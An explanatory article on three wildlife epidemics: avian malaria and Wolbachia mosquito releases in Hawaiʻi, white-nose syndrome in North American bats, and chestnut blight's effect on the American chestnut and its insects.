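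Captive breeding, which began in 2015, has kept the species alive. There were 31 birds in captivity in September 2026, according to Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026).

### Which birds are next?

Several other birds on Kauaʻi are now close to disappearing. The table combines figures from Maui Now and the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Newsletter* (2026).

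| Species | Earlier record | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ʻAkekeʻe | 98% decline from 2000 to 2012 | A few birds in October 2026 |
| ʻAnianiau | 8,703 in 2018, about 3,800 in 2023 | Fewer than 500 in October 2026 |
| Kauaʻi ʻamakihi | Steep decline by 2023 | Fewer than 500 in October 2026 |
| ʻIʻiwi (Kauaʻi population) | Steep decline by 2023 | About 160 in 2023 |
| ʻApapane (Kauaʻi population) | Stable | About 36,000 in 2023 |
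| Kauaʻi ʻelepaio | Stable | About 95,000 in 2023 |

The ʻanianiau's decline is especially alarming because the species was still fairly common a few years ago. Its 2023 estimate was 2,300 to 5,600 birds, so even from the lowest figure it would have lost more than three-quarters of its population in three years. The ʻakekeʻe may also disappear much sooner than biologists had expected. Hunt, Crampton and colleagues (2025), in *Disease-driven collapse of the native Kauaʻi avifauna*, projected that it and Kauaʻi's ʻiʻiwi would be extinct before 2050.

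The ʻapapane shows that a high death rate from malaria doesn't always lead to extinction. A single infectious bite killed more than half the ʻapapane in the laboratory trial, but the Kauaʻi population was stable overall from 1981 to 2023. A large population can lose many birds and still have enough survivors to breed.

A 2022 survey found that Maui's native forest bird populations were still collapsing. *Collapse of Endemic Hawaiian Honeycreepers on Maui* (2024) links their shrinking numbers and ranges to climate change and the spread of malaria. Before mosquito releases began, the Fish and Wildlife Service warned that some honeycreepers on Kauaʻi and Maui might go extinct within two or three years.

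### Why mosquitoes are moving uphill

Warming is making the mountain refuges smaller. Mosquitoes breed faster in warm weather, and the parasite develops faster inside them. Malaria spreads rapidly all year in the warm lowlands, causes seasonal epidemics at middle altitudes, and has historically been rare in the highest forests. Air cools about 6.5°C for every kilometre of altitude, so 1°C of warming moves these zones up roughly 150 metres.

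Kauaʻi's birds have little room to move higher because the island's highest point is only 1,598 metres. Hawaiʻi Island has much taller mountains, and some of its birds are doing better. In *Hakalau's moving castle*, Hunt, Kendall and colleagues (2026) studied birds at the island's Hakalau forest refuge. Two honeycreepers declined below 1,700 metres as the warm season grew longer, while nearly every species increased above 1,900 metres. Cool air isn't the only reason for the increase, because replanted forest has given the birds more habitat at those heights, but the new trees would help much less if mosquitoes were common there.

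*Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria* (Schneck, 2026) reports that conservationists are considering moving Kauaʻi's honeycreepers to higher islands because of this difference. They are also trying to suppress the mosquitoes by releasing incompatible males.

### The ʻamakihi that live with malaria

Some ʻamakihi have returned to the lowlands, or never left, despite constant exposure to malaria. In 2005 a team led by Bethany Woodworth reported that Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi were common in several low forests on Hawaiʻi Island, even though more than half of them were infected. Neddermeyer and colleagues describe infection experiments in which lowland birds survived much better than birds from high forests where malaria has been rare. This suggests the lowland populations evolved better defences after generations of exposure.

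The closely related Oʻahu ʻamakihi may be even better protected. Malaria is present across Oʻahu year-round, and in one unpublished experiment every infected bird survived. To look for the genes involved, Neddermeyer and colleagues compared the genomes of 35 infected and uninfected birds. They found 582 genetic variants associated with infection, including some near genes that control calcium inside cells. The parasite needs this calcium to multiply.

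With so few birds, some of those associations are probably due to chance. The study also compared birds with and without the parasite, so it can't show which genes help an infected bird survive. The results are best treated as candidates for further tests.

The Kauaʻi ʻamakihi has had no such success. Its main refuge was largely free of malaria until recently, so any protective genes had less time to spread before the population collapsed.

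ʻAmakihi that survive infection are also a reservoir for the disease. Seidl and colleagues estimated that ʻapapane and Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi contributed most to malaria transmission at the sites where house finches were rare or absent.

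## Can releasing male mosquitoes save Hawaiʻi's honeycreepers?

Releasing specially bred males has suppressed mosquitoes in other parts of the world, but it has not yet saved Hawaiʻi's honeycreepers. Birds on Kauaʻi kept declining after large releases began there in 2025. By 1 December 2026 the partnership Birds, Not Mosquitoes had paused the releases, according to The Wolbachia Project's *Episode 2* (2026). The biology behind the method is well established, but it works only if enough healthy males repeatedly reach enough of the forest.

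### Why the eggs don't hatch

*Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mother to young through the eggs. In the incompatible insect technique (IIT), biologists give laboratory mosquitoes a different strain from the one in the wild population, breed them in large numbers and release the males. When one of these males mates with a wild female, her eggs don't hatch.

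Biologists call this failure cytoplasmic incompatibility. *Wolbachia* genes alter the male's sperm before he mates. If the egg contains the same strain, its bacteria reverse the effect and the embryo develops normally. If the egg has a different strain or none, the father's chromosomes don't divide properly after fertilisation, and the embryo dies. Researchers identified the genes in 2017, but the technique is much older. Laven published a paper on eradicating the southern house mosquito back in 1967.

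Biologists release only males because male mosquitoes don't bite, so they can't give malaria to a bird. If they also released females with the new strain, those females could breed successfully with the released males. Birds, Not Mosquitoes' *Incompatible Insect Technique* explains that a male can reproduce with any female whose strain is compatible with his.

### How many males does it take?

Suppose each wild female would normally leave R daughters that survive to breed, and there are r released males for every wild male. If each female mates once and picks a male at random, her chance of picking a wild one is 1/(1 + r), so she leaves R/(1 + r) daughters on average. The population shrinks if that number is below 1, so the project needs more than R − 1 released males for each wild male.

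At R = 5, the threshold is four to one. At nine to one, only 100 of every 1,000 females mate with wild males, and they leave 500 daughters. Releasing the same number of males again raises the ratio to 18 to one, because there are half as many wild males. The technique therefore becomes more effective as the population falls.

Released males may be weaker than wild ones after growing up in a laboratory and travelling to the forest. If they are half as likely to mate, the project needs more than eight released males for each wild male. Females that mate before flying in from outside will also lay fertile eggs, however many males the project releases. The table shows the number of locally born females if R is 5 and the project releases 9,000 males every generation.

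| Generation | Equal males | Males half as competitive | Equal males, with 20 mated females flying in each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 909 | 600 |
| 2 | 132 | 764 | 288 |
| 3 | 9 | 554 | 144 |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 | 304 | 111 |
| 5 | 0 | 96 | 107 |

If the released males are weaker, the local mosquito population takes longer to collapse. It doesn't collapse at all if 20 mosquitoes arrive from elsewhere each generation, and never falls much below 106 however long the releases continue.

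Real populations don't grow fivefold every generation, because larvae compete for food and space. Each larva is more likely to survive when there are fewer of them, so R is best understood as the growth rate when mosquitoes are scarce. To plan releases, biologists also need to know how many mosquitoes live in the forest, how long they survive and how far they fly. *Assessing mosquito populations to limit the spread of avian disease* (LaPointe, 2024) gives some of the first estimates for Hawaiian bird habitat, based on releasing marked mosquitoes on Hawaiʻi Island and recording which ones were later trapped. The report came out after releases had begun on Maui.

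In its draft environmental assessment for Maui (2022), the State of Hawaii expected releases to reduce wild mosquitoes by "perhaps 90%". As a rough estimate, if malaria reduced the annual survival of adult ʻakikiki from 88% to 46%, and infections fell in proportion to mosquito numbers, a 90% reduction in mosquitoes would raise survival to about 82%. Halving the number of mosquitoes would raise it only to about 64%. The US Geological Survey warns in *Saving imperiled native Hawaiian birds* (2026) that even small increases in mosquito numbers can cause severe losses of birds.

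### From approval to mass releases

The programme took about a decade to develop, according to *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026). It received more than $49 million from the federal government and $2.4 million from the state. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2023) called IIT a critical part of the federal strategy to prevent more extinctions among Hawaiʻi's forest birds.

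In October 2023 a team released 20,000 males beside a road on Kauaʻi's Alakaʻi plateau as a pilot study, according to *The Next Tool for Saving Kaua‘i Forest Birds from Extinction Introduced* (2023), a statement from Hawaiʻi's Department of Land and Natural Resources. Larger releases began on Maui in November. By August 2024 the partners were dropping 500,000 males a week from helicopters and had released 14 million in total, Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024) reported. If R were 5 and the released males lived for a week and competed equally with wild ones, 500,000 a week could suppress a population with up to 125,000 wild males.

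Regular helicopter releases on Kauaʻi began in February 2025 and covered 3,000 acres of the plateau, according to the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project (2026). In June the partners also began using drones, which dropped biodegradable pods holding about 1,000 mosquitoes each (Lewis, 2025, *Thousands of mosquitoes are being dropped by drone over islands in Hawaii*).

### Did the releases work?

The technique had a good record against mosquitoes that carry human diseases. In 2018 researchers released about three million males in three Australian towns over 20 weeks. Mosquito numbers began to fall within four weeks, compared with untreated towns, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Scientific American cites a 90% reduction on two islands in China, but the researchers there combined IIT with radiation, which sterilises insects, so the result doesn't show what IIT can do alone.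 Both trials also targeted different species that live close to people, where crews can reach them much more easily than in Hawaiʻi's mountain forests.

Mosquito numbers in those forests vary so much with the seasons that simply comparing catches before and after a release could mislead. Penniman's *Mosquito Monitoring* describes ten months of trapping at a high site on Kauaʻi before the programme began. Crews caught few mosquitoes in winter and spring, but as many as 48 adults in seven trap-nights in August 2019. A better test compares treated forest with similar untreated forest, both before and after releases start.

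Judge, Warren and colleagues (2025) planned this kind of comparison for the birds in *A monitoring framework to assess forest bird population response*, using measurements of survival, breeding, density and range size. They warned that the populations of ʻakikiki, ʻakekeʻe, kiwikiu and Kauaʻi ʻiʻiwi might be too small for it. It may therefore be hardest to show that the releases are helping the birds in the greatest danger.

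Justin Hite, the state's mosquito project coordinator, described "seeing the mosquitoes rising and seeing the birds declining" in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Native birds suffer dramatic decline on Kauaʻi* (2026).

Releasing male mosquitoes did not prevent the collapse of Kauaʻi's ʻamakihi and ʻanianiau. But the releases covered only part of the birds' range, and some of the birds may have died before the releases began or outside the treated area. Without the releases, there might have been even more mosquitoes. Only a comparison of treated and untreated forest could show how much difference the males made.

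Greenaway reported in November that the partners were changing their strategy and that the way ahead was less clear than at the launch in 2023. The Wolbachia Project confirmed the pause in a note on 1 December but gave no reason. Traps can help identify what went wrong, because they catch released males as well as wild mosquitoes. If released males were scarce in the traps, the project would need to release more. If they were common but wild females were still laying fertile eggs, the males were probably too weak to compete. If most of the fertile females were near the edge of the treated area, they had probably flown in, and the project would need to treat more land.

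### What opponents fear

Hawaii Unites, a group that opposes the releases, sued to demand a full environmental impact statement. The agencies had relied on shorter environmental assessments. Hawaii DLNR's *Request Approval of Final Environmental Assessment* (2023), for example, asked the state land board to approve the Kauaʻi assessment and authorise a finding of no significant impact. When the Kauaʻi releases were about to start in 2025, the group's *Mass Release of Experimental Mosquitoes to Begin on Kaua‘i This Month* complained that the agencies had produced no data on the effects of the mosquitoes already released on Maui. After more than a year of releases there, it was reasonable to ask for results before extending the programme.

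The group's strongest argument is about females that workers release by accident. Hawaii Unites' *Just Three Bacteria-Infected Female Mosquitoes Released Can Cause Population Replacement* warns that a tiny number could allow the new strain to take over. This could happen in the simple model if the two strains are incompatible in both directions. With nine released males for every wild male, a female with the new strain has a 90% chance of finding a compatible mate, while a wild female has a 10% chance. Three accidentally released females would have about 315 female descendants in the third generation, when only nine wild-strain females would be left. Releasing more of the same males would then no longer suppress the population, because they can breed with the new strain's females.

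The model overstates the danger from any one accident, because three real mosquitoes could easily die before breeding. But mass releases create many opportunities for mistakes. If one in 100,000 mosquitoes were female, releases of 500,000 a week would include about five females each week. Developers have used machine learning to sort the sexes more accurately, as in the Australian trial, and a low dose of radiation can sterilise any females that are missed.

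A takeover would waste much of the programme's work, but it might not make malaria worse. In a 2024 study by Kilpatrick and colleagues, listed by the Wolbachia Project, a new *Wolbachia* strain did not change the southern house mosquito's ability to transmit Hawaiʻi's malaria parasite. Human disease is another concern. In testimony quoted by Hawaii Unites, a witness called Pang said the new strain might increase the spread of West Nile virus. He was referring to a 2014 study of a different mosquito species, so the risk in Hawaiʻi's mosquitoes is uncertain. Birds, Not Mosquitoes points out that *Wolbachia* itself cannot infect people or birds.

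Opponents also object that the releases would never end. Once they stop, the surviving mosquitoes can breed normally again. At R = 5, a population reduced by 90% could recover in two generations, although competition among larvae would probably slow the recovery. Because the effect depends on repeated releases, the partners can stop if something goes wrong, but the programme needs permanent funding. For the 2027 financial year the governor requested $1.6 million for forest bird mosquito control, according to Hawaii Unites' *Send Testimony by Sunday 3/29 at 10am to Oppose State Budget Funding*. That is about 3% of the federal money the coalition had received.

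### Killing the larvae

The main alternative already in use is Bti, a soil bacterium that kills mosquito larvae when they eat it. It also kills midge larvae, but it does not harm fish, shrimp or native stream insects when used as directed, according to a Hawaii DLNR flyer (2023). Helicopters spray it over the forest. In early tests described in Hawaii DLNR's *Updates*, enough of it reached the forest floor to kill larvae.

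On Kauaʻi, crews treated 1,200 acres in and around Koaie Canyon to stop mosquitoes from spreading upstream into one of the last strongholds for native birds. The Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project reports that they were treating 2,000 acres by the end of 2025. Crews have to keep spraying and get the spray into the pools where mosquitoes breed.

Bti and IIT could work well together. If Bti killed half the larvae that would otherwise become adults, R would fall from 5 to 2.5. Managers would then need to release more than 1.5 males for each wild male, instead of more than four. Bti can also kill the larvae of females that mate elsewhere and then fly in, which IIT can't do.

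Chemical insecticides would be much riskier than releasing males. They could kill native damselflies and fruit flies, according to Ammon News' *Thousands of mosquitoes are being dropped by drone over islands in Hawaii*, and they are hard to apply in dense forest. The partners don't use genetic modification either, although Birds, Not Mosquitoes' *Mosquito Control Methods* notes that University of Hawaiʻi scientists are studying it. One form of it, a gene drive, is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. It could spread through a mosquito population after a small release, avoiding the cost of releasing males indefinitely, but it would be much harder to stop.

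### Moving birds and breeding them in captivity

Moving ʻanianiau to mosquito-free forest on Maui or Hawaiʻi Island could help them sooner than mosquito control on Kauaʻi, but the new forest has to stay free of mosquitoes. Penniman reports that when biologists moved forest birds on Maui several years ago, they found that mosquitoes had spread to higher elevations than earlier surveys indicated. Hite expects Maui and Hawaiʻi Island to face the same losses as Kauaʻi unless people act, though he thinks there is still time to prevent them.

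Captive breeding protects birds from mosquitoes immediately. Only two ʻanianiau were in captivity before the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project began adding more in 2024. By the end of 2025 there were 18, with 12 males and six females. Because every chick gets half its genes from its mother, the shortage of females speeds up the loss of genetic variety. Under the standard formula, 4 × 12 × 6 ÷ 18, the flock would lose variety as quickly as one of 16 birds with equal numbers of each sex, or about 3% per generation. The project therefore plans to collect more eggs and perhaps more adults. The birds' descendants will still need somewhere safe from malaria.

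Disease can also spread inside a breeding centre. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Bird sanctuary on Maui reports honeycreeper deaths* (2026) describes an unexplained illness at the Maui Bird Conservation Center that killed more than a third of all known ʻakikiki. Keeping each species at several centres limits how many birds one outbreak can kill, and the captive ʻanianiau are already divided among three.

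## Why has white-nose syndrome not yet ended a bat species?

White-nose syndrome has not ended a bat species because a few bats survive in many of the caves it has reached, and because most of the species it harms also live outside the area it has devastated. Local losses can still be almost total. More than 3,000 little brown bats once hibernated in New Hampshire, but surveys there in the winter of 2018 found one, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2018).

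### How the fungus kills a bat

*Pseudogymnoascus destructans* grows best at about 12.5°C and stops growing above about 19°C, so it can't grow on an active bat, whose body is much warmer. A hibernating bat loses this protection because it enters torpor, in which its body cools and its immune system is largely inactive. *The evolution of a bat population with white-nose syndrome* describes how the fungus then spreads over the bat's muzzle, ears and wings and grows into the skin, where it consumes hair follicles and glands.

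Hibernating bats live on stored fat until spring. In the month or two before hibernation, a little brown bat's fat rises from 7% to 27% of its body weight. All hibernating bats wake occasionally, and warming up uses much more fat than staying cold. Infected bats wake more often, and *Frequent Arousal from Hibernation Linked to Severity of Infection and Mortality* linked this to worse infections and death.

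A bat with enough fat for 12 wakings can wake once every 15 days for six months. If infection makes it wake twice as often, it runs out of fat after three months, when there are still no insects to eat. Infection also damages the wings and dries the bat out, so some bats may die of dehydration before they starve. Those that survive until spring may find it harder to feed and breed.

### How far has it spread?

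The earliest evidence of white-nose syndrome in North America dates from February 2006, near Albany, New York. By 2012 the disease had killed an estimated 5.7 to 6.7 million bats. A 2023 study, *Species‐specific responses to white‐nose syndrome in the Great Lakes region*, reported it in 38 US states and eight Canadian provinces.

White-nose syndrome is still spreading west. Patterson (2026), in *Parks Canada working to curb spread of deadly white-nose syndrome in Alberta*, reports that a Parks Canada biologist saw weary bats that had fallen from the walls of a cave in Jasper National Park. The first detections of the fungus in Glacier and Yellowstone national parks came in October 2026, according to Moosetrack Megan (2026) in *Fungus linked to deadly bat disease detected in Glacier, Yellowstone national parks*. Finding the fungus doesn't always mean that bats are ill. By about 2020, biologists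 had confirmed the disease in 12 species and found the fungus on six others with no sign of disease.

### How many bats have died?

The broadest analysis comes from Cheng, Reichard and colleagues (2021), in *The scope and severity of white-nose syndrome on hibernating bats*. They measured the decline by comparing winter counts from before the fungus arrived with counts from about five to seven years after its detection. The counts came from more than 200 sites in 27 states and two provinces and spanned 1995 to 2018.

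| Species | Average decline in winter colonies | Share of range the disease had reached | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern long-eared bat | 100% (97–100%) | 79% | Bats at about 21% of former sites, usually fewer than ten |
| Little brown bat | 98% (96–100%) | 36% | Mostly small colonies, and one of more than 10,000 |
| Tricolored bat | 93% (90–100%) | 59% | No colony of more than 1,000 |
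| Big brown bat | 35% (13–54%) | 32% | Colonies of much the same sizes as before |
| Indiana bat | 28% or 84%, depending on the model | 93% | Most of the large colonies |

The 100% figure for the northern long-eared bat is a rounded average, since some of its colonies survived. For the Indiana bat, the researchers preferred the lower estimate because a few very large colonies had declined much less than the many small ones. For example, if nine caves with 100 bats each lose 90% of them, and a tenth cave with 10,000 loses 10%, the total falls by only about 17%, even though the typical cave loses 90%.

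These estimates apply to the sites that biologists monitor, which are not a random sample. Bats also hibernate in buildings and rock crevices, where people rarely count them. Big brown bats use buildings fairly often, so cave counts may cover only a small part of their population.

More recent reports describe small recoveries in some places where the disease arrived early. Bats were slowly increasing in Nova Scotia in 2026, according to *Nova Scotia's endangered bats slowly rebounding after population decline* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Biologists had also found small signs of recovery in New Brunswick, as The Weather Network (2026) reports in *N.B. devastated bat world offers cause for a bit of optimism*. *Endangered bat species caught in North Carolina for the first time* (Myers, 2026) reports that biologists there caught an Indiana bat for the first time in over a decade. One bat shows that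 the species is still present or has returned, but gives little information about its numbers. These reports do not change the overall picture of a severe decline across eastern North America.

### Why the 2010 forecast was too pessimistic

Frick and colleagues (2010), in *An Emerging Disease Causes Regional Population Collapse*, warned that the little brown bat could disappear from the north-eastern United States. Milius reported in Science News that the disease was killing an average of 73% of the region's little brown bats a year and that, in the worst case, the population would be gone in 16 years. According to a 2010 UC Santa Cruz release, regional extinction was likely if deaths and spread continued as they had in the first four years.

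Those 16 years ended in 2026, and the species still lives in the region. PBS's *Little brown bats provide glimmer of hope against a species threatening fungus* describes a cave in Dorset, Vermont, where most bats now seem to survive the winter and spread across New England in summer. In Maine, a state biologist said in 2022 that little brown bats seemed to be increasing.

The outcome differed because the death rate fell. If a colony of 10,000 shrank by 73% every year, about 14 bats would be left after five years and one after seven. Cheng and colleagues found an average decline of 98% at that stage, which would leave about 200. Geography may explain part of the gap, because their data included southern and midwestern caves, where losses were generally less severe. But a constant death rate of 73% would also have emptied the Dorset cave long ago.

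Frick noted in 2010 that deaths from a new disease sometimes slow once it has killed the weaker animals. The forecast was therefore reasonable if nothing changed, but it was a poor guide to what would happen after the first epidemic.

### Why some bats survive

The fungus can persist in a cave without bats, so low numbers alone don't protect the survivors. McCallum and colleagues, citing a 2022 study by Grimaudo and colleagues, write that whether a population lasts appears to depend on the temperature and humidity of its roost and on traits of the bats.

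The best evidence that temperature matters comes from little brown bats in the Midwest. *Continued preference for suboptimal habitat reduces bat survival with white-nose syndrome* reports that the fungus grew fastest on bats that chose relatively warm roosts in early winter, and that researchers were less likely to find those bats again. The fungus was also present in colder roosts, but it grew more slowly there.

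Survival improved each winter after the first epidemic, and the average temperature of occupied roosts fell by about 1°C. Many bats in warm caves had died, so a larger share of the remaining bats lived in cold ones, whether or not any had learned to avoid warm caves. Once the researchers accounted for this change, survival no longer improved over time. The bats in these caves may have evolved better defences, but the recovery can be explained without that. Some bats may also have moved away or been missed in the counts, which would make survival look lower than it was.

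*White-nose syndrome survivors do not exhibit frequent arousals* found that surviving little brown bats in the eastern United States woke about as often as bats did before the disease. They also used colder places, and the study suggests that extra fat may have helped them. A bat with more fat can survive more wakings, but this advantage may not last. *Shifting effects of host physiological condition following pathogen establishment* points out that body condition varies between seasons and years, so a trait that saves bats during the first epidemic may be less useful later. If fatness depends mainly on the autumn food supply, the survivors may not pass it on to their young.

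### Why European and Asian bats can live with the fungus

The fungus probably came to North America from Europe or Asia, where bats have lived with it for much longer. European bats have apparently had millennia to adapt, judging by a 2016 study by Hoyt and colleagues that McCallum and colleagues cite.

*Skin Lesions in European Hibernating Bats Associated with Geomyces destructans*, which uses an older name for the fungus, documents skin damage in infected European bats. Yet *Host, Pathogen, and Environmental Characteristics Predict White-Nose Syndrome Mortality* notes that nobody has recorded mass deaths in Europe, whereas about 90% of bats in North American hibernation sites die after the fungus arrives. European bats must therefore be resistant or tolerant, but we can't tell from the lesions alone which matters more.

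This history doesn't guarantee that North American bats will reach the same balance. Any European species that failed to adapt may have disappeared long before biologists could record it.

### Which species could still be lost?

The northern long-eared bat is in the greatest danger. Its range extends into western Canada, but Cheng and colleagues report that the vast majority of its known winter sites are in the area the disease has reached. Three caves in Maine historically held 60 to 100 of these bats, but a count in winter 2019–20 found none, according to Vermont Public's *A bat has been listed as endangered as its population dwindles* (2022). Biologists still catch some in summer, so a few must be hibernating elsewhere. There is some evidence that the species stays active in winter near the coast, which might help it avoid the worst of the disease.

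The tricolored bat has also lost its large colonies, but it was still present at 93% of its monitored sites. The little brown bat is less likely to disappear because its range is wide, although the disease has spread since Cheng and colleagues measured its overlap with that range. In western North America, most hibernating bats don't gather underground in large groups, so winter counts there may miss a decline.

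The Indiana bat faces a different risk because a few sites hold much of its population. One bad winter at those sites could do more harm than the loss of dozens of small colonies.

All these bats recover slowly. A female little brown bat has only one pup a year. A population reduced to 2% of its former size has to grow fifty-fold, which takes about 100 years at 4% annual growth and 41 years at 10%. Another threat could eliminate a small colony during that time.

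Treatment might help bats recover sooner. Parks Canada crews have spread a mixture of bacteria in Alberta's bat caves to protect the bats, and Bat Conservation International announces a vaccine in *WNS VACCINE* and asks for help delivering it. Either treatment would be hard to use on the northern long-eared bat, because most of its remaining colonies contain fewer than ten animals.

### Did the loss of bats harm people?

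The fungus doesn't infect people, but it may have caused more than a thousand infant deaths by leading farmers to use more insecticide. Insect-eating bats eat at least 40% of their body weight in insects each night, including many crop pests, so farmers who lose bats have a reason to spray more. Frank (2024), in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, estimated that farmers used 31.1% more insecticide after the disease reached their counties and that infant mortality rose by 7.9%.

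Frank used a method called difference-in-differences to compare 245 US counties that the disease reached with other counties in the same 27 states, before and after it arrived. If insecticide use rose by 3 kg per square kilometre in affected counties and by 1 kg elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 2 kg. Anything that raised use equally everywhere would cancel out.

Frank estimated that insecticide use rose by 2.7 kg per square kilometre and that infant deaths, excluding accidents and homicides, rose by 0.54 per 1,000 births, or 1,334 additional deaths between 2006 and 2017. Farmers' crop revenue also fell by 28.9%. Frank put the total cost, including the deaths, at $39.4 billion.

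Several checks support the result. The two groups of counties followed similar trends before the disease arrived. Infant deaths from accidents and homicides, which insecticides shouldn't affect, did not rise afterwards. The disease also reached counties in different years, so any other cause would have had to spread along much the same path at the same time.

*Bats, bugs, and babies* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025) argues that Frank's study does not show that insecticides caused the infant deaths. The study links the disease to insecticide use and, separately, to infant mortality, but doesn't test whether deaths rose most where insecticide use rose most. From the fourth to the sixth year after the disease arrived, estimated insecticide use kept rising while infant mortality fell. For most individual years, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, and the results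 became statistically significant only when Frank combined years.

The critics also object that a county's first detection is a poor measure of when, and by how much, its bats declined. When Frank used estimates of bat losses instead, the median county loss of 100,000 bats predicted only 0.007 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. That is less than a seventieth of the main estimate, although Frank warned that the bat counts were not representative of whole counties.

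They also make a weaker objection, that county averages can hide changes in individual mothers' incomes or access to healthcare. That is true, but such changes would still have to follow the disease from county to county to explain the result. In a reply quoted in *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025), Frank makes a similar point and says that the effects of many different insecticides are too complex for this study to estimate a direct relationship between dose and deaths.

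The increase in insecticide use is the more convincing finding, because it follows directly from the loss of a predator of pests. The link to infant deaths is plausible but much less certain. Lower farm income might also have affected infants' health, although Frank tested economic conditions and found that they did not explain the rise in deaths. The critics suggest measuring insecticides in people's bodies, which researchers could still do before and after bats die in counties the disease has not yet reached.

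## How did chestnut blight remove a dominant tree that still exists?

Chestnut blight removed the American chestnut from the forest canopy by killing its trunks, but left many roots alive. New shoots from these roots rarely live long enough to produce nuts, so the species has survived for more than a century without recovering.

### How the blight spread

Kula and Shockley (2015) estimate in *The Hopkins Notes and Records System and its value for contemporary research* that chestnuts once made up about a quarter of the trees in the forests of the eastern United States. The nuts fed people, livestock and wild animals. In 1911 one railway station in West Virginia shipped 155,000 pounds of chestnuts (about 70 tonnes), according to *The Lesser Chestnut Weevil (Curculio sayi)*.

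In 1904 Herman Merkel, chief forester at the Bronx Zoo in New York, noticed open wounds on the trunks of the zoo's dying chestnuts. According to Northern Woodlands, the fungus responsible, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, had arrived on Japanese chestnuts. Asian chestnuts resist the blight, so an infected nursery tree could look healthy. By 1950 the disease had spread through the American chestnut's entire range, according to The American Chestnut Foundation's *Chestnut and Invertebrate Extinctions*.

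Early attempts to stop the blight failed. *The Chestnut Weevil and the Power of Staying Curious* (Santos and Charles, 2026) describes workers spraying chestnuts in 1912 at what is now Longwood Gardens in Pennsylvania. The trees were dead by 1915. Elsewhere, people cut chestnuts to save the timber before the blight arrived (*The American Chestnut*, 2024), and they may have felled some trees that would have survived.

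The usual estimate is that about four billion trees died, but nobody counted them. *Phenology and Monitoring of the Lesser Chestnut Weevil (Curculio sayi)* repeats an earlier estimate of four billion chestnuts across 800,000 square kilometres, which works out to 50 per hectare. That density is plausible for a forest with 200 good-sized trees per hectare, a quarter of them chestnuts. But farmers had cleared much of the land by 1900, so the true number may have been lower.

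According to the same paper, chestnuts made up more than half of the forests' basal area, the combined cross-sectional area of all the trunks. That figure probably describes the places where chestnuts were most abundant, because if only a quarter of the trees were chestnuts, their trunks would need at least three times the cross-sectional area of other trees' trunks, on average.

### Why the trunk dies and the roots live

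The fungus enters through a wound and grows into the cambium, the thin layer of dividing cells between the bark and the wood. It releases oxalic acid, which kills living cells, and feeds on the dead tissue. The dead patch, or canker, spreads around the trunk. Once it forms a complete ring, sugar from the leaves can't reach the roots and the trunk can't grow new wood to carry water upwards.

The roots often survive because the fungus does badly in soil, where other microbes compete with and attack it. Growers can treat a canker by packing damp soil against it for a few months. This can save a garden tree, but it wouldn't work in a forest, where new cankers keep forming high on the trunks.

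After the trunk dies, buds at its base produce new shoots. These may grow for years, but their bark cracks as they thicken, and the fungus gets in again. The fungus survives even when chestnuts are scarce because it also lives on dead bark and on some oaks, which it usually doesn't kill.

Soil protects the roots from blight but not from *Phytophthora* root rot, another introduced disease. Santos and Charles name root rot as a second cause of the chestnut's collapse. It kills the roots, so an infected tree may have nothing left to resprout from.

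### A living species that rarely reproduces

In September 2022, Charles and McKenna examined 61 American chestnuts in Pennsylvania and Maryland and found that only six were reproductive (*Did the Functional Extinction of the American Chestnut … Result in the Extinction of the Greater Chestnut Weevil?*, 2024). A chestnut also needs pollen from another chestnut to produce fertile nuts. If one tree in ten flowers, and each tree has three others close enough to exchange pollen with, fewer than 3% of the trees will flower near another flowering tree.

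Ecologists call the American chestnut functionally extinct. Estimates based on forest inventories put the number of living stems in the hundreds of millions, but most are thin saplings. Kula and Shockley estimate that only hundreds of trees in the historical range produce nuts. The Red List classes the species as Critically Endangered.

The lack of seed also makes it hard for chestnuts to evolve resistance the way some frogs have. A shoot from an old root has the same genes as the trunk that the blight killed. Useful combinations of genes can spread only if trees live long enough to breed.

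### What happened to the forest and its insects

Oaks, hickories and red maples grew into the gaps, so the land stayed forested. But wildlife lost a dependable food. Chestnuts flower in early summer, when frost is unlikely, and produce a good crop in most years, whereas acorn crops often fail. Still, biologists don't attribute any vertebrate extinction to the loss of the chestnut. Passenger pigeons ate the nuts, but they had almost vanished from the wild before Merkel noticed the blight.

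Insects that fed only on chestnut were in more danger. In *Insects of American Chestnut* (1978), Opler listed at least 60 moth species that fed on chestnuts of any kind in North America. Seven had been found only on American chestnut, and Opler considered their survival uncertain. The American Chestnut Foundation names seven chestnut moths that the Red List later recorded as extinct, but the evidence for three of those extinctions has since proved unsound.

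| Moth | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| *Synanthedon castaneae* | Found again in 1985 |
| *Coleophora leucochrysella* | Found again, by 2020 at the latest |
| *Ectoedemia castaneae* | Now considered part of another species |
| *Argyresthia castaneella* | Last recorded in 1915 |
| *Ectoedemia phleophaga* | Possibly extinct |
| *Tischeria perplexa* | No known rediscovery |
| *Swammerdamia castaneae* | No known rediscovery |

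The clearwing moth *Synanthedon castaneae* went unrecorded for almost half a century before its rediscovery, according to Recently Extinct Species' *Synanthedon castaneae (Busck, 1913:102)*. *The Rediscovery of the Clearwing Chestnut Moth, Synanthedon castaneae*, by Anagnostakis, Welch and colleagues, later reported it from Connecticut. A second moth, *Coleophora leucochrysella*, was rediscovered in 2020, though the IUCN still lists it as extinct, according to Artensterben's *Amerikanische Sackmotte Coleophora leucochrysella*. Kula and Shockley had already counted two of the lost moths as recovered in 2015, so the 2020 record may not have been the first.

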